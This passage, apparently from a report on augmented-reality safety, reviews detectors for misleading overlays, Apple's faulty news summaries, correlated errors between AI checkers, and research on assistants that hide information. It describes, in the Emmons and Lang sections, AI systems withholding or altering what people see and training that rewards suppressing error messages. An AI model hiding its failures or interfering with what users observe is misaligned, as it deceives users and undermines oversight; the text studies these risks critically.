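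This part was right about 82% of 114 image pairs. It caught 84% of the manipulations, and 74% of its alarms were correct. These figures imply that 44 of the pairs contained a manipulation, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have been right about 61% of the pairs. A smaller open model, LLaVA, caught 95% of the manipulations but also flagged nearly all the other pairs, so it was right about only 43%.

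Requiring a realistic appearance reduces false alarms, but ViDDAR could then miss obviously fake objects that hide real ones, such as the virtual flowers that hid a bin in the experiment by Wang and colleagues.

### VIM-Sense: comparing words and symbols

VIM-Sense, the 2025 system, first uses text-recognition software to extract the words from both images. It then gives GPT-4o the words and the images, and prompts it to describe the real scene and the virtual content, consider whether that content changes the scene's meaning, and answer yes or no.

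Xiu and Gorlatova made 452 pairs of short videos to test it. They filmed 307 pairs from pictures on a monitor and the rest in real places. In 241 pairs the virtual content changed the meaning, and in the other 211 it was harmless, though often similar in appearance. The researchers labeled the pairs, and 26 people then rated 40 pairs each. The raters' average agreement with the labels was 4.53 out of 5.

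The table shows how often VIM-Sense classified pairs correctly, compared with a simple program that only checked how much of the text had survived.

| Change | Example | VIM-Sense | Text check only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character replaced | Exit 3 becomes exit 8 | 86% | 72% |
| Phrase replaced | "Traces of nuts" becomes "traces of milk" | 95% | 48% |
| Phrase hidden | A white circle covers the number on a speed-limit sign | 86% | 90% |
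| Phrase added | Text invites drivers to park beside a no-parking sign | 93% | 51% |
| Symbol replaced | The arrow on a one-way sign points the other way | 93% | Not tested |
| Symbol hidden | An electricity warning disappears | 92% | Not tested |
| Symbol added | A false U-turn sign appears | 77% | Not tested |

Overall, VIM-Sense was right 89% of the time. Its accuracy was 87% without the extracted text, and 63% with neither the extracted text nor the step-by-step questions. The choice of model also mattered, as Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 75% with the full method.

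The instructions told the model that the user "is not so easy to be fooled or get confused". With that wording, VIM-Sense missed 26 manipulations and raised 24 false alarms. When the researchers instead told the model that users were easily fooled, it missed 13 but raised 125 false alarms. The assumption that users are hard to fool seems optimistic, given how many of Wang and colleagues' participants took virtual blocks for real ones.

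False alarms would probably be a bigger problem outside the laboratory, where most overlays are harmless. Suppose one overlay in 1,000 changes the meaning of something. At the test's error rates, VIM-Sense would catch about 9 of the 10 harmful overlays in every 10,000 and raise more than 1,100 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real. The real share should be higher, because Xiu and Gorlatova deliberately made many of their harmless examples resemble attacks. Even so, wearers might soon learn to ignore the alarms.

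### What a seven-second delay means

The group has reported an average delay of 7.17 seconds on a mobile device. *Toward Safe, Trustworthy and Realistic Augmented Reality User Experience*, which describes both detectors, attributes this figure to VIM-Sense. ViDDAR's check for changed meanings took longer, at 9.62 seconds, or 12.3 seconds over a less direct network connection.

In 7.17 seconds, a person walking at 1.4 metres a second covers about 10 metres, and a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 100 metres. A warning about the cyclist would arrive about 3.6 seconds too late.

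The measurement also came from favourable conditions. It is the average of 30 indoor trials in which a phone communicated over Wi-Fi with a nearby computer, which sent the images to GPT-4o. Timing started when the user pressed a button to request a check, so the measurement doesn't include the time someone would need to become suspicious.

The delay would matter less if the glasses checked content before displaying it. A sign doesn't move, so the glasses could leave the original Japanese visible until the translation passed the check, and the traveller would wait only a few seconds. This wouldn't work for directions in a moving car, which could pass the turning before the arrow appeared.

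### Newer detectors

A follow-up from the same group found a model with similar accuracy but a much longer delay. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models under Contradictory Virtual Content Attacks in Augmented Reality*, Xiu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 312 videos from a Meta Quest 3 headset. In half of the videos, two pieces of virtual content contradicted each other. For example, an icon showed a car was unlocked while a message stated the door was locked. Ten people reviewed the researchers' labels and largely agreed with them.

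GPT-5 was the most accurate, at 88%, but took 19.3 seconds on average. GPT-4o scored 85% in 7.3 seconds. The fastest model, a small version of Alibaba's Qwen, took 4.1 seconds but scored only 58%, compared with 50% for guessing. Newer models would probably be more accurate, but they would also need to answer several times faster to help someone crossing a road.

These scores aren't directly comparable with VIM-Sense's because the task was different. The models needed only the augmented view, not a raw image, but they looked only for contradictions between virtual items. If a malicious app displayed one false sign that no other virtual content contradicted, they would have nothing to find. GPT-5 also made mistakes when there was a contradiction. In one video it failed to recognise a sun icon as virtual, and in another it failed to detect that an arrow led to a lift that was out of order.

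Another approach is to compare the current view with earlier ones. *A Neurosymbolic Framework for Interpretable Cognitive Attack Detection in Augmented Reality* (Chen, Andreyev and colleagues, 2025) describes CADAR, a system that uses a vision-language model to list the objects in each frame and the relationships between them. CADAR raises an alarm if an object's description or appearance suddenly differs from recent frames, or if an important object is missing for two frames in a row.

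CADAR identified the type of manipulation correctly 80% of the time, compared with 69% for Google's Gemini 2.5. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers scored CADAR on individual frames and Gemini on whole videos. CADAR also depends on having seen the scene before the manipulation. With 11 earlier frames it caught about 80% of changes to text, but with three it caught only about 55%, so it would be of little use if a sign was false from the moment it came into view. Single-character changes, such as a 3 changed to an 8, were also difficult to detect.

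Better graphics may make changes of meaning harder to detect. *Harnessing Vision-Language Models for Perceptual Quality Assessment and Autonomous Content Adjustment* (2026) describes software that adjusts the size and position of virtual objects to fit the scene, and 90% of participants agreed that it helped. The same software could make a misleading overlay more convincing.

### Apple's news summaries

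AI summaries can change the meaning of text in the same way. In December 2024, an iPhone feature that summarises notifications falsely told some BBC readers that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing UnitedHealthcare's chief executive, had shot himself. The alert appeared beside the BBC's logo, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. It therefore misrepresented both what had happened and who had reported it. Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025) describes another alert, which announced that Luke Littler had won the world darts final before the match had started.

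The BBC complained in December. Apple responded in January 2025 by promising to make it clearer that AI had written the summaries. After further criticism, Apple suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps and italicized those from other apps.

Apple brought back news summaries in July 2025 in a test version of the iOS 26 operating system, with an option to report a bad summary, according to MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025). People who turned them on saw a warning in red: "Summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines. Verify information." AppleInsider's *Apple brings back notification summaries for news in iOS 26* notes that no other category of app had such a warning. Apple also labeled each news summary "Summarized by Apple Intelligence."

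It is less clear whether the summaries became more accurate. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here's what's new* said Apple revealed little about what it had changed. Its writer used to see about one wrong summary a week and couldn't remember any since the feature returned, but that is only one person's experience. During the test period, heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* reported that strange news summaries had appeared again.

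The feature is still available in iOS 27, the current version. Apple's *iPhone User Guide* explains how to turn summaries on or off and choose which notifications to summarise. The phone can also move notifications it classifies as important to the top and silence others, so it can affect what people notice as well as what they read.

Readers can learn from Apple's labels that a summary could be wrong, but not which summaries are wrong. A phone can check this more easily than a pair of glasses can, because it has the exact text of the original notification and most news alerts can wait a few seconds. A checker could have searched for any notification reporting that Mangione shot himself and withheld the summary when it found none.

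Checking summaries one at a time wouldn't catch every distortion. AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) tested the model behind Apple's summaries on 200 invented news stories. The summaries mentioned the main character's ethnicity 53% of the time when the character was white, 64% when the character was Black, and more than 80% when the character was Hispanic or Asian. Each summary could be accurate, so the bias can be detected only by comparing many of them.

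The model also invented associations in 15% of 900 ambiguous social situations, compared with 6% for a Google model a third its size. AI Forensics accessed the model through Apple's tools for app developers (The Decoder, *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*), so the notification feature itself may behave somewhat differently.

### When the checker makes the same mistake

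A second language model, like a separate recogniser, helps less if it shares the first one's mistakes. Suppose two models each miss 10% of misleading signs, and their mistakes have a correlation of *r*. The chance that both miss the same sign is:

0.1² + *r* × 0.1 × 0.9

Both models miss the same 1% of signs if their errors are uncorrelated, and the same 2.8% if the correlation is 0.2. With a correlation of 0.77, they both miss the same 7.9%, so the second model hardly helps.

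The higher figure comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while the paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The calculation above is only an illustration, because forecasting is very different from reading signs, and an event that surprises everyone will produce errors in every forecast.

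Studies of other tasks have found the same problem. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models share more errors if they are accurate, come from the same developer or have the same basic design. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors became more similar as models became more capable. Upgrading both the AI and its checker could therefore reduce the number of mistakes while making the remaining ones harder to catch.

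If GPT-4o mistranslated a sign and then checked its own translation, it might well repeat the mistake. The tests of ViDDAR and VIM-Sense don't measure this risk, because people designed the misleading content in them.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) describes a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answer. The test gives two models a claim and its logical opposite, such as "This sign allows parking" and "This sign does not allow parking". Exactly one must be true, so if both models accept both claims, they share an error. But the test won't detect a shared error if both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

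A simpler checker may help more than a second language model. The text-only program took about one second and was slightly better than VIM-Sense at finding hidden phrases. A program that only compared the digits on a sign before and after an edit could catch a changed exit number, even if a language model would classify the new number as plausible, but it couldn't detect an arrow pointing the wrong way.

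### Scenes with more than one correct reading

ViDDAR and VIM-Sense both need an unaltered raw image. If an AI edited the camera video before the detector received its "raw" copy, the two images would match and the detector would miss the edit. With clear glasses, the overlay and the street combine only in the wearer's eye, so the software has to calculate what the wearer sees. A small error could make an arrow seem to point at the wrong door.

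Even with a perfect raw image, people may disagree about whether the meaning has changed. In VIM-Sense's test set, changing "traces of nuts" to "nut ingredients" counts as harmless because both warn people with allergies. But someone who can safely eat traces of nuts would make a different decision after reading the second label. The test set's reviewers also agreed less about symbols than about text. They knew the videos contained virtual content and could compare both versions, which a person wearing the glasses can't do.

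Sometimes an overlay correctly contradicts the raw view. Suppose a street sign allows parking, but the city has closed the street today for a market, and the glasses display "No parking today". VIM-Sense looks for added information that contradicts the real scene, so it could flag this correct and useful notice as an attack. To judge the notice properly, a checker would need to verify whether it came from the city, which it can't do from the two images alone.

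## When an assistant that shares our goals would still hide something

The safeguards so far deal with bugs, missed detections and companies with their own motives. Emmons and colleagues prove that a rule against hiding things could do harm if the glasses never made a mistake and their software had exactly the same goals as the wearer. In some situations, even such a perfect assistant can get the best result only by hiding something.

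### The assistance game

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and an AI assistant who work towards the same goal. Both receive the same payoff, but only the person knows what they want, so the assistant has to infer it. Earlier analyses assumed that both could see the whole situation. Emmons and colleagues study a partially observable version, in which each may see things that the other can't. In symbols, the game is

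M = ⟨S, {A_H, A_A}, T, {Θ, R}, {Ω_H, Ω_A}, O, P₀, γ⟩

where H stands for the human and A for the assistant.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the pedestrian's glasses |
|---|---|---|
| S | Possible states of the world | A cyclist is coming, or the road is clear |
| A_H, A_A | Actions open to each player | Cross or wait; show or hide a poster |
| T | Chance of each next state, given the current state and both actions | Where the cyclist will be in a second |
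| Θ, R | Possible preferences, and the payoff that follows from them | How much the pedestrian values speed |
| Ω_H, Ω_A | What each player can observe | The displayed view; the camera data |
| O | Chance of each pair of observations, given the new state and both actions | What the display shows if the glasses hide the poster |
| P₀ | Chances of each starting state and preference | How often cyclists use this street |
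| γ | How much later payoffs count, from 0 to 1 | Whether arriving soon matters more |

A player's policy sets the probability of each action, given everything that player has seen and done so far. A pair of policies is optimal if no other pair has a higher expected total payoff.

Finding an optimal pair is extremely hard in general, so the theorems describe an ideal that real software can only approximate. *AssistanceZero* (2025) reports that a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm failed on a larger assistance game and proposes a method that plans ahead instead.

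An action is observation-interfering if the assistant has another action that would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate payoff but give the person a more informative observation, in Blackwell's sense. Requiring equal effects excludes ordinary trade-offs, such as skipping a report to finish an urgent job. The definition is slightly too broad, because it also counts hiding a fact that the person already knows.

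### An assistant that exposes its own failures

In one example, an assistant installs CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics chips, on a remote computer that keeps no log. The installation works half the time. The person then either does nothing, which is worth 0, or runs an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed.

Without a log, running the experiment would yield −0.5 on average, so the person does nothing. If the assistant switches logging on, the person runs the experiment only after a success and gets 0.5 on average. The optimal assistant therefore switches logging on, even though this reveals its failures.

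This example illustrates a general theorem. If the assistant has no private information, meaning that the person's observations determine everything the assistant observes, some optimal pair of policies includes no interfering actions. The proof replaces each interfering action with its more informative alternative. A person with the fuller view can still do whatever they would have done with the poorer one, so the change can't reduce the payoff. The argument requires the person to play optimally.

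### Passing on what only the assistant knows

Now suppose the person asks for a list of CUDA versions. Ten exist, some are available, and only some of those work with the person's other software. The list shows which versions are available, but only the assistant can tell which are compatible. It can't send a message and can only remove versions from the list, which gives it 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible actions. Every action except removing nothing is interference. The reward is 1 for installing an available, compatible version and 0 for anything else.

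Suppose six versions are available and two are compatible. With the full list, the person has to guess and succeeds a third of the time. If the assistant removes the incompatible versions, any choice succeeds. Emmons and colleagues prove that every optimal pair of policies in this game includes interfering actions. The person doesn't need to know that the assistant removed anything, and can treat the short list as complete.

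The assistant can send a message instead of hiding something. If it has a channel to the person that can carry everything it observes, some optimal pair has no interfering actions. Labeling four of the versions "incompatible" would work as well as deleting them. But the theorem assumes that messages take no time or effort and that the person understands them. Emmons and colleagues expect hiding to remain relevant in practice because reading takes time and people misunderstand. For example, a pedestrian with under four seconds to spare may have no time for an explanation.

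The short list hides something from a person who doesn't know why versions are missing, because they learn less from it than from the full list. But if they know that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions, they can learn from the short list which versions are compatible, which they couldn't learn from the full list.

Emmons and colleagues therefore add a second definition, for whole policies. A policy interferes if another policy with the same effects on the world would better inform a person who knows which policy the assistant is following. Under this definition, doing nothing can also count as interference. If an assistant knows that a door is locked, trying the handle in front of the person would change only what the person knows, so not trying it is interference.

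They prove that every assistance game has at least one optimal pair of policies in which the assistant doesn't interfere in this sense. To show this, they choose an optimal pair that leaves the person with the least uncertainty about the world. If the assistant interfered in that pair, it could switch to a more informative policy. The new policy would also be optimal, since the person could still act as before, but it would leave the person with less uncertainty, contradicting the original choice.

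The theorem guarantees only that such a pair exists. It may depend on a code that no real person would use.

### Finding out what the person wants

A person has to choose between two computers, called nodes, for a job. They care a lot about whether a node is built around graphics chips (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and a little about whether the processors come from Intel or AMD. The assistant knows neither preference. Later it must choose between a GPU node and a CPU node for the person, with a payoff of 10 if it picks the type they favour and 0 if it doesn't.

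Today, though, both nodes are CPU nodes, so the person's choice would reveal only whether they like Intel or AMD. The assistant can make one of the two look like a GPU node and watch what the person picks. Suppose every preference is equally likely:

- With the true view, the person gets the processor they like, worth 1, and the assistant's later guess is worth 5 on average. The total is 6.
- With the false view, the person gets the processor they like only half the time, worth 0.5 on average, but the assistant then chooses correctly, worth 10. The total is 10.5.

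A person who always acts on their immediate preferences, which Emmons and colleagues call acting naively, therefore does better with the false view. They prove that in every optimal pair for this game, either the person doesn't act naively or the assistant interferes by both definitions. A channel from the assistant to the person doesn't help, because the person has the information the assistant lacks.

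If the person plays optimally, the assistant has no need to interfere with what they see. When faced with two CPU nodes, the person could pick the first to signal "I prefer GPUs" or the second to signal "I prefer CPUs". But nobody would do this without agreeing on the code beforehand. Giving the person a channel to state their preferences is more practical. With channels in both directions, every assistance game has an optimal pair of policies in which the person acts naively, takes the view at face value and sees everything.

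The assistant in this example invents something as well as hiding something. The pedestrian's glasses would do the equivalent by displaying a fake vegetarian restaurant to see whether the wearer walks towards it. They could ask about the wearer's diet instead. Emmons and colleagues reply, correctly, that an assistant with many decisions to make can't ask about all of them, but one question would cover every restaurant on the trip.

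### Making a choice easier

Hiding information can also help when neither side has private information, if the person makes mistakes. In the third example, someone has to run a command with one of two settings. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can display the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a short summary, which shows only which setting is better. With the summary, the better setting is worth 4 on average.

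The model assumes that people choose an option worth *u* with a probability proportional to e^(βu), a pattern called Boltzmann rationality. When β is 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the person picks the better option more reliably. Mistakes are therefore common when the options are close in value and rare when they are far apart. With β = 1:

| What the person reads | Value of the better setting | Chance of choosing it | Average payoff |
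|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, large difference | 7 | 99.9% | 6.99 |
| Manual, small difference | 1 | 73.1% | 0.73 |
| Summary | 4 on average | 98.2% | 3.93 |

The two manual cases average 3.86, so the person does slightly better with the summary. Emmons and colleagues prove that for every positive β, there is a game in which the best assistant must interfere for this reason.

The gain here is less than 2%, and it depends on β. At β = 0.5, when the person makes more mistakes, the manual does better, 3.71 to 3.52. In a single decision like this one, giving more information never hurts a person whose choices are close enough to random, so users' frequent mistakes are a poor argument for hiding things from them.

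The example also has little to do with the manual's length. In the calculation, the person understands both documents perfectly, although Emmons and colleagues introduce the example by saying that a longer document is easier to misread. The person does worse with the manual because learning that little is at stake makes them careless. Clutter is a better-supported reason for showing people less, but the model leaves it out.

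In *Should I stay or should I show?*, Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026) trained software to predict when showing people an AI's advice would reduce their errors. They first tested it on decisions that people had already made with and without advice. People sorting fraudulent emails from legitimate ones were correct about 79% of the time without advice and 76% when they always had it. Showing advice only in the cases the software selected would have raised accuracy to about 81%. When people identified noisy pictures, advice usually helped, so showing it almost every time was best.

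They then ran two studies with 545 new participants. Those who got advice when the software chose to show it identified 80% of pictures correctly, compared with 77% for those who asked for it themselves. With emails there was no significant difference. This may be partly because people followed email advice 96% of the time when they had asked for it, but 85% when they hadn't.

These results support withholding some information, but the software withheld only an AI's opinion. Everyone still saw the whole email or picture, so a rule that protected the raw view would have allowed this.

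### What hiding costs in a shopping game

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game with five products. Each has two qualities, which are random numbers between 0 and 1, and its value is their sum. The person sees only the first quality. The assistant sees the second quality of some or all of the products, and can act on this only by hiding products. It does best by hiding those with the lowest second quality, but this may hide a product whose first quality is excellent.

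In 30,000 simulated rounds, hiding anything lowered the payoff when the assistant had no information of its own. The more the assistant knew, the more products it was worth hiding, up to a point. When the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five products, which amounts to choosing for them.

In the extreme cases, the average payoffs follow from the rules. A careful person here always picks the visible product with the highest first quality.

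| Products hidden | Assistant knows nothing, careful person | Assistant knows every second quality, careful person | Assistant knows every second quality, random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.38 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.42 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.42 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

If the assistant could instead print the second quality next to the first, a careful person would always find the best product and average about 1.48. In this game, a good label works better than hiding, which works better than silence.

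### Allowing for what the assistant hides

Emmons and colleagues use the word "interference" rather than "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still have calibrated beliefs, meaning that things they consider 10% likely happen 10% of the time. Interference only makes such a person less certain. The proof treats the assistant as a part of the environment whose behavior the person knows.

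If the assistant changes its policy between rounds, the person needs to know its original policy and the rule for updating it. They don't need to know which policy they face, as long as they have accurate probabilities for the possible ones. Suppose half of all glasses hide one cyclist in ten, the other half hide none, and a pedestrian doesn't know which kind they're wearing. If the raw view would show a cyclist in one look out of a hundred, the pedestrian should estimate about a 0.05% chance that an empty view is hiding one. That estimate is right on average across wearers, but it is too low for the half whose glasses hide cyclists.

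Few real users could do this. The policy of a large AI model is spread across billions of numbers, and even its developers can't write it down as a list of what it will hide. An update can change it overnight. The wearer would also have to do the calculation while crossing a road, and the experiments on altered views suggest that most people wouldn't realise they needed to do it.

Economists have a more hopeful argument, which *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) applies to AI. If buyers assume the worst about whatever a seller leaves out, sellers have a strong reason to disclose everything. But wearers can assume the worst about an omission only if they notice it. The paper also argues that designers have more reason to maximise how much people use a system than how much it benefits them, and that users who understand AI least are most at risk.

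A narrow policy is much easier to know. A traveller can remember and use the rule "These glasses hide restaurants that are closed, and nothing else." They can then infer from an empty shopfront that any restaurant there is closed, just as the short list of CUDA versions was informative. A company that wants its glasses to help users by hiding things therefore has a good reason to choose rules it can state in one sentence, even if a more complicated policy would score slightly higher.

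### When training rewards a good impression

Developers have to train real assistants to pursue our goals, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare two results and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. Lang, Foote and colleagues ask in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) what happens when these evaluators see only part of what the system did.

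The system then learns to maximise how good its work looks, J_obs, which can differ from how good it is, J. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which evaluators overrate the work, and E⁻ the average amount by which they underrate it. Then

E⁺ − E⁻ = J_obs − J

If the policy that looks best isn't actually the best, it looks at least as good as the best policy but performs worse, so its J_obs − J must be larger. This requires a higher E⁺ or a lower E⁻. Lang and colleagues call the first case deceptive inflation, because the system looks better by making people overrate it. They call the second overjustification, because the system does worse work to make a better impression. They prove that at least one must occur, assuming that each state of the world always produces the same observation.

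Their main example is another CUDA installation. A failure that appears in the log costs 5. The system can also suppress error messages, and because people dislike concealment, a hidden failure costs 5 + *r*. An evaluator who sees nothing in the log about CUDA thinks there is a probability *p* that the system hid a failure, and otherwise assumes that it never tried. Silence therefore looks like a loss of *p*(5 + *r*), and hiding failures looks better whenever

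*p*(5 + *r*) < 5

If *r* = 5 and the evaluator is 20% suspicious, a hidden failure is an actual loss of 10 but looks like a loss of 2, while a disclosed failure looks like a loss of 5. Training would therefore teach the system to hide its errors.

A more suspicious evaluator fixes that problem but can create another. If *p* is above 50%, the system no longer benefits from hiding. But when an installation is so likely to fail that the system shouldn't attempt it, a suspicious evaluator also marks the system down for the silence in the log, even though it hid nothing. The system then learns to attempt the installation anyway, just to put something in the log.

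Unlike the perfect assistant in the assistance game, which switched logging on, this system learns to suppress errors because its payoff depends on what an evaluator believes rather than on whether the software works. If a maker trained the pedestrian's glasses on wearers' ratings, the glasses could learn to remove a street sign that showed their directions were wrong. The theory doesn't establish how often this happens in real products, but Emmons and colleagues cite two experiments in which optimising for human feedback taught language models to mislead people.

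Lang and colleagues show that the gap between J_obs and J disappears if evaluators know the system's policy and reason perfectly, but call these assumptions unrealistic. Calibrated beliefs depend on much the same assumptions. A developer could instead build the evaluators' limited view into the training. In a small test with simulated evaluators, this produced the best policy in three of the four cases where ordinary training had failed. In the fourth, the evaluators' choices were consistent with more than one set of goals, and more feedback of the same kind couldn't have shown which set was right. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) works out when a developer can recover people's goals in this way, but assumes the developer already has a complete model of how those people form their beliefs.

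### What a hard rule costs and what it buys

An invariant against hiding protected facts applies to every assistant, including one that would hide them only for the wearer's good. The examples above suggest that a short list of protected facts would rarely interfere with such an assistant. The list wouldn't include software versions, products or closed restaurants. It also wouldn't include most AI advice, so the glasses could still hold back an opinion that would confuse the wearer.

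The rule has a drawback when hiding a protected fact would help. Suppose the glasses receive a signal that the cyclist is about to turn off, while a tram is approaching from the other side. Removing the cyclist would leave the tram as the only moving thing in view, but the invariant forbids it. The glasses can still mark the tram. The theorem about messages implies that hiding would be unnecessary if the pedestrian understood the mark perfectly, so the drawback is whatever the pedestrian loses by having to take in both the mark and the cyclist.

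A rule requiring full disclosure to everyone would have greater drawbacks. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes a game in which an attacker and a defender both trust the same AI. The defender's expected payoff stays at 1/2 if the AI reveals everything, but rises to 3/4 if it reveals only part. This is a good reason to limit the rule to the wearer's own view.

In return, the rule protects people whose assistant turns out not to share their goals. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) study the related problem of deciding how much patient data to give an AI that may be misaligned. More data increases the benefit if the AI is aligned and the harm if it isn't.

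Freedom to hide things works the same way, and the shopping game allows a rough calculation. If a careful person takes the shelf at face value, an assistant that knows every product's second quality can raise the average payoff from 1.33 to 1.42 by hiding products. An assistant with the opposite goal could lower it to 0.67 by hiding everything except the product with the worst second quality. The possible loss is eight times the possible gain, so letting the assistant hide products is worthwhile only if the chance that it is hostile is below one in nine.

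The stakes are far more uneven with a cyclist. Hiding one might save the pedestrian a moment's attention when it is helpful, but could put them in hospital when it is harmful. If the harm were 10,000 times as large as the benefit, letting assistants hide cyclists would make sense only if fewer than about one assistant in 10,000 would misuse that freedom. Outside testers, including METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, would struggle to establish a figure that low for a modern AI model.

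That would take about 30,000 tests with no failures, by the same calculation that gives 300 tests for ruling out a 1% miss rate.

The rule is also easier to enforce than a ban on harmful hiding, because a tester doesn't have to work out why the glasses removed the cyclist. Emmons and colleagues note that an assistant may hide things for a mixture of good and bad reasons, and suggest that future systems could disclose their interference and let users override it. That seems a sensible default for everything outside the protected list. The glasses could still hide closed restaurants, as long as the traveller could see that some were missing and bring them back.

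## What people can still check for themselves

Most of the evidence a wearer could use to judge the glasses comes through the glasses. The traveller, for example, can bring back hidden restaurants only if the glasses correctly report that some are missing. If a fault hides an open restaurant, the same fault may keep it off the list of hidden ones, and the traveller has nothing to compare the list with.

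Some evidence doesn't pass through the AI filter. Wearers can take the glasses off, touch an object or ask what a friend sees, and other people can later compare the camera video with the displayed images. A wearer's check could prevent a collision with a cyclist the filter has hidden, but only if it takes no more than about two seconds. Designers, auditors and regulators have far more time, but their checks can only prevent later collisions.

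### A button that shows the raw view

Wang and colleagues propose a "reality verification mode" that would bypass everything apps draw. They also asked participants about a control called "Escape to Reality", which would hide all virtual content with one tap. Either would reveal the bin under the virtual flowers. But if an AI had edited the cyclist out of the camera video, there would be no virtual object to hide, and the cyclist would stay missing. The button therefore has to show unedited video, and the AI must not be able to control it.

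The switch should also be instant, since even a brief blank between two views makes a change much harder to find. A smooth fade could hide the difference too, though it might look nicer.

A wearer who presses the button and looks carefully can catch things that the glasses have covered, removed or invented. The button helps less with translation, because a traveller who can't read Japanese can't check the translation of a Japanese sign.

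The bigger problem with the raw-view button is that it helps only someone with a reason to press it. A pedestrian who sees an empty street has no such reason, so they would check when a cyclist is hidden only by chance. Someone who checks one crossing in 20 would catch 5% of hidden cyclists. If they met a hidden cyclist about every 100 days, as in the earlier example, they would catch one about every 2,000 days, or five and a half years. They could catch them all by checking at every crossing, but then the glasses might as well show the raw view at crossings automatically.

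### Teaching wearers to be suspicious

Training might give people a reason to check. *Just stop doing everything for now!* (2025) describes an experiment in which 20 students in mixed-reality headsets worked in pairs, from separate rooms, to build a rocket from virtual pieces. Beforehand, the researchers showed them definitions of common cyberattacks, much as an employer might train new staff. In one round, dragging a piece could move a different one. In another, some pieces responded only when the participant walked up to them.

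About 30% of participants reported no attack when the wrong piece moved, and more than half reported none when pieces stopped responding from a distance. They blamed the headset, the network, their partner or their own technique. About 30% also reported an attack in a round that had none, because the headset misread their pinching gestures. Participants were therefore less than twice as likely to report an attack when pieces had stopped responding as when there was no attack. The sample was small, though, and training about altered views might work better than the briefing, which covered ordinary computer attacks.

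Being fooled once doesn't seem to stop people from being fooled again. In Wang and colleagues' block task, 15 of the 22 people who mistook a virtual block for a real one did so more than once. Wang and colleagues still recommend education, and compare the situation to the early days of phishing, when people first had to learn that the threat existed.

General warnings can also make people doubt things that are real. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, researchers told people that at least one of five videos was a deepfake. Only 21.6% picked out just the fake, and nearly half flagged more than one video. Such doubt could be dangerous for someone wearing AR glasses. In a scenario from Wang and colleagues' workshops, an attacker adds virtual flames to a room that is actually on fire, and the wearer dismisses all the flames as virtual and stays.

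### A sign that something is missing

A permanent sign that something is missing, like the one on ships' chart displays, would give wearers a more specific reason to check. The glasses could draw a thin outline around anything they had painted over, and the wearer could tap it to see what was there. An outline should work better than a notice in the corner, because people found changes in photographs much faster when they knew which object to look for.

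The outline should follow the part of the image that the software has replaced, regardless of how the software labeled what was there. If it labels the cyclist as part of a poster, its list of removed objects will include the poster but not the cyclist. An outline around the edited area would still enclose the place where the cyclist was, and the pedestrian would know not to rely on that part of the view. Edits that the software fails to record would get no outline, so the outline also depends on the independent checker.

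A sign that the glasses have hidden something is nearly useless if it is always on, because the pedestrian learns nothing from it about a particular crossing. If the glasses hid something at only one crossing in 50, the pedestrian could realistically check whenever the sign appeared. They would catch every recorded removal by checking 2% of crossings, whereas random checks at 5% of crossings would catch one in 20. Designers can therefore make the sign more useful by removing fewer things near roads, which also reduces the danger directly.

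This design borrows from practice at sea and from experiments on photographs, so a maker would need to test it with people wearing headsets.

### Labels on synthetic content

A label can tell people that a wet-floor sign is virtual, but not that a cyclist has been removed from view, because only displayed objects can be labeled. Wang and colleagues want the platform to tag every displayed object with its origin, either the physical scene or an app. Eighteen of their 26 participants wanted visible marks to depend on the situation rather than always appear on everything.

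Much of the evidence about labels comes from studies of online content. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues asked 1,354 people to judge the claims in 24 social media posts (*That's another doom I haven't thought about*, 2025). The posts combined true and false claims with AI-generated and human-made images. Some participants saw "AI-Generated" labels and others saw none.

When a false claim came with an AI image, people judged it correctly 84.9% of the time if the image was labeled and 82.1% if it wasn't. But participants who saw labels were more likely to believe false claims with human-made images and to doubt true claims with AI images. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones than people who saw no labels. They seem to have used the label to judge whether the claim was true. If wearers do the same, a virtual object that lacks its label could become more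 convincing.

Labels can also go missing. C2PA, an industry standard, attaches signed information about an image's origin to the file, but anyone can remove that information by taking a screenshot.

Even people who believe a label may still rely on the content. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people a video in which a fictional official appeared to admit taking a bribe. In their second experiment, viewers then rated whether he was guilty, from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes).

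| Video | Warning | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Confession drowned out by noise | None | −0.29 |
| Deepfake | None | 2.14 |
| Deepfake | "Deepfakes exist" (in substance) | 0.73 |
| Deepfake | This video is a deepfake | 0.62 |
| Real | None | 2.18 |
| Real | This video is a deepfake (untrue) | 1.29 |

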